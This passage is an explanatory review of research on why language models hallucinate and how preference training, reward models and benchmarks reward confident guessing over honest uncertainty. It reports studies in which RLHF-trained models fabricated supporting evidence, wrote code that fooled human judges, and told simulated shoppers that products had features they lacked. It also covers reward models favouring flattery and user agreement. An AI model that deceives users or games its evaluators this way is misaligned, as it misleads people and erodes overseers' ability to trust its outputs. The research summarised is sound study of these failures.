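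This result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can correctly produce a sum that nobody has written down. The framework also defines truth only by what the source might contain. Das and Srivastava tested a milder case by training simple word-sequence models on about 2,350 customer reviews. The two researchers and four language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. The failure rate closely followed the innovation rate, although a text that fails to resemble a review is very different from a false claim by a chatbot. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on the meaning of outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

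Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show why it is difficult for a model to memorise the facts it has seen and abstain on everything else, even with perfect data. They treat every statement outside the stored facts as one the model should reject, then limit its memory. Under the logarithmic loss common in training, the best use of limited memory is to give the same high confidence to every fact and some false statements, and zero confidence to the remaining false statements. Forgetting some of the facts, or being a little unsure of everything, would use the memory less efficiently.

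Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item is on a list, have a similar trade-off. A filter that never misses a listed item but wrongly accepts a share ε of the others needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per item, which is 6.6 bits for 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%. Halving the rate of false acceptances takes one more bit per stored fact. Raising the confidence threshold for a language model's answers also reduces false acceptances, but the model then refuses some questions it could have answered correctly.

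Guo and Li saw the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book numbers. They argue that even models with billions of parameters can run short of room for random facts, because grammar and reasoning take up the same space and reduce the training loss more. If they are right, their account fits invented references better than the once-seen argument does, because a title can appear several times in the data and still be poorly stored. It also explains why looking facts up helps, since an external source removes the memory limit.

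### Why guessing pays

If post-training can remove hallucinations, something else must explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to grading. Most tests count only right answers, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed used this kind of grading. The exception, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful abstention might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

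They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A penalty of k points makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of k ÷ (1 + k), and putting t/(1 − t) in place of k gives exactly t. The table applies the rule to a guess with a 60% chance of being right. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of the guess | Better choice |
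|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

Examiners have long used penalties like these, but Kalai and colleagues propose something newer, which is to state the penalty in the question itself. They call this an open rubric. It lets a single model guess freely in a quiz and abstain when the stakes are high. Kalai and colleagues also want to add such rules to the main benchmarks, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

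Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This lowered ordinary accuracy from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. With a stated penalty of one point, however, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, raising GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped slightly when the instructions set no penalty and asked for a best guess, but in that case the researchers had changed the safeguard so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below the zero they would have received for never answering.

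A comparison in the same paper shows how much accuracy can depend on a model's willingness to guess. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the instructions asked for a guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, but GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

Open models followed stated thresholds less well. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points unless the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". For up to 40% of a model's questions, its decisions across thresholds were inconsistent with the rule. A model that abstains at a 50% threshold but answers the same question at 90% can't be comparing one fixed confidence estimate with the threshold. Stating the penalty makes the test fair, but doesn't ensure that the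 model can use that information.

Training experiments support the link between rewards and guessing. In *KARL* (2026), a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else made a model more accurate on factual questions but eliminated abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a design in which admitting uncertainty earns as much as a right answer. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, then did so on 55.2% of the questions in one test. Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. With a fixed three-way reward in *KARL*, many early batches of answers contained only errors and abstentions. Abstentions earned more than errors, so the model learned to abstain before it had found the right answers.

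These experiments concern rewards during training, but Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks is that developers effectively optimise for scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is likely, but they don't measure how strong the effect is. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on about half of SimpleQA and scored below o4-mini on accuracy, so leaderboard pressure is evidently not always decisive.

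*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from benchmarks to reward models. If the people who compare answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher, and RLHF then trains the language model to favor them.

### The charge of indifference to truth

Some philosophers and other critics make a stronger claim about this process, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. In Frankfurt's account, a liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether their statements are true.

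DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that RLHF produces bullshit in this sense. Raters favour complete, confident answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. The training that follows does not reward truth as such. In one of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot without access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and apologised only when the user questioned it.

Frankfurt's bullshitter has motives, which a language model may lack. DeVilling answers that the definition can also apply to a process, so that an assertion is bullshit if it is governed by its effect on the audience rather than by evidence. On this view, better calibration doesn't solve the problem, because a well-calibrated model can still state every answer with no sign of doubt. DeVilling proposes that developers reward wording that matches the strength of the evidence.

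RLHF seems to discourage the errors that raters can detect. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers, which would be unlikely if truth played no part in the reward. But errors that raters miss, such as a well-formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist, can persist.

Language models can produce confident falsehoods even when their reward depends on truth. The right-or-wrong reward in *KARL* depended only on correctness, and the model still stopped abstaining. Base models also produce plausible errors before any rater has seen their answers. A fabricated answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's training rewarded truth.

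DeVilling presents the paper as conceptual and offers no new data, and some of the evidence cited is weak. DeVilling cites a comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to medical questions over physicians' answers, and infers from this that style drove the preference. But the comparison did not assess accuracy separately, so the preferred answers could also have been more accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that its own measure of indifference to truth rose with RLHF.

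A broader version of the charge doesn't depend on RLHF. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) argues that everything a language model writes, true or false, is bullshit because the model has no algorithm for truth. If so, the label applies equally to base models and chatbots, so it can't show that preference training made anything worse. The premise is also doubtful, because Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity carried information about whether its answers were correct. The result in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* suggests that a reward can train a model to use such information.

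### No prediction about the trend

These arguments explain why a gap between fluency and factual reliability exists, but not whether it will widen. More training data can move the once-seen bound in either direction, since a larger collection repeats familiar facts but also adds obituaries and town meeting minutes whose facts appear nowhere else. Larger models have more memory, but developers may use it for other skills. Rewards for abstaining can change from one release to the next. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, which is consistent with their proofs. Their theorem also assumes that the text is plausible, so it includes no measure of fluency to compare with changes in accuracy.

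## How people and reward models judge polished answers

RLHF can make answers more polished without making them more accurate, either because raters miss false statements or because the reward model gives more weight to style than the raters did.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two experiments with paid online workers. The first used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four models and some human writers. One group of workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Using a regression, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating by 0.95 points and breaking the requested format by 0.76, but a factual error lowered it by only 0.35. Raters who treat "I don't know" as a refusal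 would therefore encourage guessing, much as benchmarks that score only accuracy do.

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about style, such as to sound authoritative or to sound unfamiliar with the topic. Workers looked for factual errors in 1,500 answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

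| Style instruction | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers found errors most often in the cautious answers and least often in the assertive ones, but the researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. Workers reported about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in the assertive answers, and more than half as many in the cautious ones. An assured tone misled workers more than complex language did, since they reported similar error rates for simple and complex answers.

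The researchers knew what they were testing, and they checked only about 60 answers in each style. Their figures for assertive and ordinary answers differ by only two or three answers, which is weak evidence that an assertive tone makes a model less accurate. The difference between the workers' figures and the researchers' is much larger. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors.

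Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality across all the answers. They could not tell whether an assertive tone raised the quality ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. The models are from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but there is less reason to think that raters have changed.

### What readers believe

Raters compare answers, but most users read a single answer and decide whether to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

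Readers given the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers to doubt. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did not do measurably better.

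Readers of the multiple-choice answers were also overconfident, perhaps partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have trusted them too much. The choice of questions would not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

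Steyvers and colleagues then varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

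People had less confidence in answers that began with the warning "I am not sure", and their judgements improved when this warning matched the model's token probabilities. The second result comes from selecting the matching cases after the experiment, so it needs a direct test. Better warnings did not help people choose the right option in the multiple-choice questions, because few of them knew the subject. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

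Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce mistakes. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity afterward. When told to express doubt, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take plain, unhedged statements as confident assertions. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this research beyond English and finds that people relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. It estimates the risk that a reader will rely on a false answer by multiplying that rate by how often a model is confidently wrong. The estimate is almost 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. If people trust both models equally, most of this difference comes from the models' accuracy, so a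 more accurate model can mislead fewer people even if readers do not become more careful.

Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Their average confidence in their decisions was between 5.7 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale, whether the system explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. Confidence was about 0.25 points higher when the system's certainty was high, but only 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct. The result does not contradict the finding about longer explanations, because participants were rating confidence in their own decisions.

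### How a rater's bias becomes a score

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. For each comparison in the data, training reduces −ln P, where P is the probability the formula assigned to the answer the person chose. If people choose one kind of answer over another with frequency p, the best lead for that kind is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

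The standard formula for training reward models has no term for truth. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that standard training does not require a reward model to separate causes of quality, such as factual accuracy, from features that merely accompany good answers, such as length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, an open dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of two answers had a structured format, such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. If a reward model learns this preference as an effect of format alone, a structured format adds ln(0.655 ÷ 0.345), or 0.64 points, to an answer's score.

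If raters notice a false detail only one time in ten and otherwise choose at random, they pick the accurate answer 55% of the time, so accuracy adds ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20 points. If the two effects add up, a false answer in list form scores 0.44 points more than an accurate answer in prose, and the formula predicts that 61% of raters will prefer it. If raters noticed nine false details in ten, accuracy would add 2.94 points, far more than the list format does. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would measure their bias more precisely but would not remove it.

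### Length, format and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested trained reward models. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that they became longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs of answers. Across all five features, the reward models and other AI judges disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

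Reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs for structured answers, but on more than half for jargon and vagueness. When two answers in the Skywork sample differed in jargon, people had chosen the one with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, so a slight imbalance in the data may have become a strong bias in the reward models. Across the rewritten pairs, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). Raters are therefore not the only source of bias, and in this test they resisted some of the padding that reward models favoured. Vagueness could also hide unreliability, because a vague claim is harder to prove false.

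Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, studied five features of style: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. In their opening example, the question is why leaves change colour in autumn. A short answer correctly describes the loss of chlorophyll, while a long one with bold text refers to a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the true one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference gives the false answer a 50.4% probability of being preferred, so in this example the model failed to penalise the made-up hormone but did not strongly prefer the answer containing it.

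Results on RM-Bench, which tests how sensitive reward models are to style, are more persuasive. The better answer has the more elaborate style in some of its pairs and the plainer style in others. The table shows how often three reward models scored the better answer higher. INF is a 70-billion-parameter model that then led RewardBench, which also uses pairs of answers with a known better one. The last two rows show attempts to correct FsfairX.

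| Reward model | Better answer more elaborate | Better answer plainer |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF | 92.8% | 52.4% |
| FsfairX, score adjusted for length | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, style-related neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Even the largest model did little better than chance when the better answer was plainer. Adjusting FsfairX's scores for length largely reversed the bias and left its overall accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds neurons whose activity varies with the five features and holds that activity at a typical value. This method avoided overcorrection but did not make FsfairX less sensitive to style on this test.

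Developers have tried to remove reward models' preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the newer RewardBench2, on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, one of ordinary length (171 words on average) and one padded to about 477 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer no more often than chance when it was of ordinary length, but did well when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded version and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Reward models therefore no longer always favour longer answers, but a penalty for length can also conflict with accuracy.

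### Stated confidence

Hedging lowered the scores that reward models gave to both right and wrong answers. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others as plain statements. An ideal reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. But all five reward models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in choosing correct answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

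In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias with numerical confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench and added random confidence scores, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. The models also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high score and the better answer had a low one.

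Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack answers with explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn this bias from raters comparing such scores. They may instead have generalized a preference for assured language to numerical scores. A "worse" answer in this experiment is also not necessarily false, because paired answers can differ in length and tone as well as correctness.

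Reward models differ in how they score expressed confidence. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and checked whether the label that scored best matched the answer's correctness. The correlation was 0.35 for the best reward model and essentially zero for the oldest. A reward model can capture some information about when confidence is justified and still penalise honest hedging.

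Agreement with the user can also outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which each reward model gave the right answer the highest score, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Some evidence suggests that a reward model can detect a particular false detail. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to give a meaningful score after each token, instead of only at the end. In one example, an answer lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while a standard reward model's running score was mostly noise. This is only one example, and the error is a simple numerical one. An invented date in a biography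 would be a harder test, because the reward model would need to have learned the right date.

### How leaderboards adjust for style

Leaderboards that rank models by which answers people or AI judges prefer have the same problem. One remedy is to add the difference in style between the two answers being compared to the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting this formula to the votes gives a value for each style feature and a score for each model, which the leaderboard can use to rank the models as if their answers had the same style. Chatbot Arena's style control does this with answer length and counts of headings, lists and bold text.

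Suppose one model wins 60% of its comparisons with another, which is a lead of 0.41 points. If longer answers account for 0.30 of those points in the fit, the adjusted lead is 0.11 and the expected win rate falls to 53%.

AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, reports a raw and a length-controlled win rate. Shinoda and colleagues give both rates for versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they trained with preferences from different reward models.

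| Version | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 26.1% | 1,968 |
| Trained with GRM | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| Trained with GRM and a length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |

The adjustment reverses the ranking of the two trained versions and reduces GRM training's gain from 15.4 to 11.4 percentage points. The remaining gain still reflects a judge's preference, and the judge may have missed false statements.

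Adjusting for length can lower the score of an answer that is longer because it contains more correct information. It can also leave other biases in place, such as a preference for an assertive tone, which misled raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment and is harder to measure than word count or bold text.

### From a biased score to a trained model

A language model trained with a biased reward model will not necessarily exploit the bias. The reward can reinforce a favoured feature only if the language model produces it during training, and the usual penalty for changing too much may limit the effect. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models learn the biases they found in reward models, and they note that the starting model, training algorithm and sampling method also matter.

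A bias that is large in specially constructed pairs may have little effect on ordinary answers. In another test, Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each mathematics problem and used a reward model to pick the best one. Removing the part of the reward model's internal activity linked to length raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias therefore reduced accuracy very little in this test, although the result may not carry over to biographies or legal advice, where answers are harder to check.

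Leng and colleagues' training results also show that the reward model's bias towards high confidence is not enough on its own to worsen calibration. They trained Llama 3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, and measured how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. After ordinary PPO, expected calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the instruction-tuned starting model, although they write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model remained uncorrected, the error rose in nine of twelve. The bias apparently did most harm when training asked the language model to state its confidence.

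A model's calibration error can fall even as its confidence rises, if its accuracy rises more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ordinary PPO raised Llama's accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% when it answered without writing out its reasoning, and its calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.17. If all of that error was overconfidence, Llama's average stated confidence rose by about one percentage point. For Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO increased calibration error in five of six comparisons across CommonsenseQA and two other tests, though never by more than 0.014.

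Hosking and colleagues found tentative evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. But the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Isolating it requires testing the same model before and after preference training, which can also show whether evaluators become worse at catching the model's errors.

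## Experiments that compare a model before and after preference training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models before and after RLHF and had people judge their answers. The training made the answers more convincing but barely more correct, and people became worse at recognising the wrong ones.

### More approval without more right answers

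Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known solutions. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. APPS is a collection of difficult programming problems, with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. Unit tests are automatic checks of a program's output, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

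Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to answer the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write the programs, first by fine-tuning on example solutions and then with PPO. They ran the reading task once with a reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on QuALITY answers and once with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

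The judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten computing and electronics students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written each one. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | APPS, two simplest tests |
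|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Human false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Wrong answers approved, change per 100 answers | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| Right answers approved, change per 100 answers | −5 | +1 | 0 |

The human false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't depend on which questions the model learned to answer.

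The last two rows follow from the changes in approval and error, assuming that the number of right answers stayed the same. A judge errs by either approving a wrong answer or failing to approve a right one. On the programming task, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to incorrect programs. With the task-specific reward, judges approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. They were then wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, although this figure counts "unsure" as a rejection.

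The error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward and 90% on the programming task, so a few gullible judges don't account for the result. The judges also put in at least as much effort when checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for both versions' reading answers, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

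### What made the wrong answers convincing

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the evidence made up after RLHF fitted the argument better. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported its answer with quotations full of statistics on economic benefits, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The judge accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. The original model also contradicted itself more. In one case it began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed its error, while the trained model defended the same option throughout.

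The programming model's errors became harder to find in a different way. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so judges relied on running tests instead of reading the code. Each judge wrote three to five tests, and the incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the judge caught only the original model's error.

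To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers to the reading questions and only programs that passed every official test. Correctness improved, so the models could have learned more than they did under the ordinary rewards. In a sample of 160 questions per task, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The reading model's explanations stayed unconvincing because this reward did not improve them, and judges often marked its answers "unsure".

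Wen and colleagues tried to detect the RLHF-trained programming model's errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe they adapted had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on this one.

The time limits probably enlarged the effect. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so judges had to rely on the argument and whatever parts of the passage they could find. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the human feedback companies use comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each comparison.

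The programming reward was also only a stand-in for human approval. Its correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, close to the judges' correlation with each other (0.63) and higher than the correlation between their verdicts and true correctness (0.49). Because a program computed this reward, the experiment also points to a risk in RLVR, where an automatic check that covers too little can reward a convincing wrong answer, just as a hurried rater can.

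The size of the effect in current models is unknown. A stronger model would make fewer errors on these questions, but those errors might be harder for judges to spot. Later experiments with Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other newer models found related effects, but they used different designs and did not repeat the timed judgements.

### More statements, more of them false

Wen and colleagues' models gave one answer per question, but in longer answers, training can also change how many statements a model makes. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues measured this at each stage of post-training Llama 2 70B, using Min and colleagues' 183 biographies and an automatic version of FActScore. The table gives the average number of supported and unsupported statements per biography.

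| Version of Llama 2 70B | Supported | Unsupported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After instruction tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| After instruction tuning and preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| After FLAME's version of both steps | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

Instruction tuning on human-written responses added about six supported statements and 13 unsupported ones. Preference training added about four supported statements and eight unsupported ones. In each step, roughly 70% of the additional statements were unsupported. The preference step used direct preference optimisation, and the instruction-tuned model scored the answers, so human raters' mistakes did not directly cause this increase. An AI judge preferred the resulting answers to the earlier version's 72.9%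 of the time on AlpacaEval's general requests.

Preference training had a mixed effect on the share of statements that were false. It raised the FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6 on factual questions from AlpacaEval, but lowered it from 54.4 to 52.9 on another set of factual prompts. On both sets, the model wrote more and made more unsupported statements, so someone who reads the whole answer encounters more false statements even when their share falls.

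Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to find out why instruction tuning on good answers would add false statements. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, both from memory and with retrieved passages, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set. The biographies written with passages were more accurate, scoring 55.4 compared with 39.1 for those written from memory. But the copy trained on them was less accurate when it wrote without passages, scoring 35.7 compared with 37.9 for the copy trained on the biographies from memory.

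Preference training widened this difference. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer biographies written with passages over those written from memory, its FActScore fell to 23.5. When they instead trained it to prefer the higher-scoring biographies among those it had written from memory, its score rose to 41.6. They conclude that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to produce similar details that it lacks the knowledge to get right. The results fit this explanation well, although they did not directly measure which facts the model knew.

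FLAME trains models differently on requests for facts than on requests for stories or advice. For factual requests, instruction tuning uses the base model's own answers instead of human-written ones. Preference training then adds pairs of answers in which the preferred one has a larger share of statements that a checker can support from retrieved passages. Compared with standard training, FLAME cut unsupported statements by 6.5 per biography and slightly increased supported ones, without lowering the AlpacaEval result. Much of the change was in answers about obscure subjects. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, for example, the standard model gave a detailed account with many errors, while the FLAME version wrote less.

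The base model still had the highest FActScore, although it wrote the shortest biographies. The remedy also used similar automatic fact-checkers for training and evaluation, so part of the improvement could come from statements that such checkers accept too easily.

Quantity also matters in persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, and had 466,769 of the chatbots' claims rated for accuracy by an AI model with web search. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

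Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. On two versions of Llama 3.1, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. It also added about one factual claim per conversation. Selecting replies for persuasiveness therefore reduced accuracy without any change to the language model's parameters.

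The false claims did not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, persuasion rose with the number of claims, but with that number held constant, more inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of including more information. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the chatbots made an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. They therefore made nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

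Instruction tuning on persuasive conversations, by contrast, raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. This partly conflicts with FLAME's finding that better training examples can make a model less accurate. The source of the examples may matter, and so may the task, since one study used political arguments and FLAME used biographies of obscure people.

The largest difference was between two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to new post-training by OpenAI. OpenAI has not published the details, so the comparison can't show which step was responsible or whether preference training was involved.

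### Claims that the user cannot check

The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task could see the passage. In the main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which simulated a shop, the customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has a list of product features. The customer asks for a feature, such as 5G support. The researchers varied whether the list said the cheapest product had the feature, said it lacked the feature, or had no entry for it. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the share of answers that said the cheapest product had the feature.

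| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. But the customer got less accurate information, because the model recommended the feature in most cases whether or not the product had it.

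To test whether the model had lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them, the researchers compared its claims with its internal probabilities. They put the same matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and used the probability of the first token of its reply as its "belief". Their Bullshit Index measures how weakly claims depend on beliefs:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (m₁ − m₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

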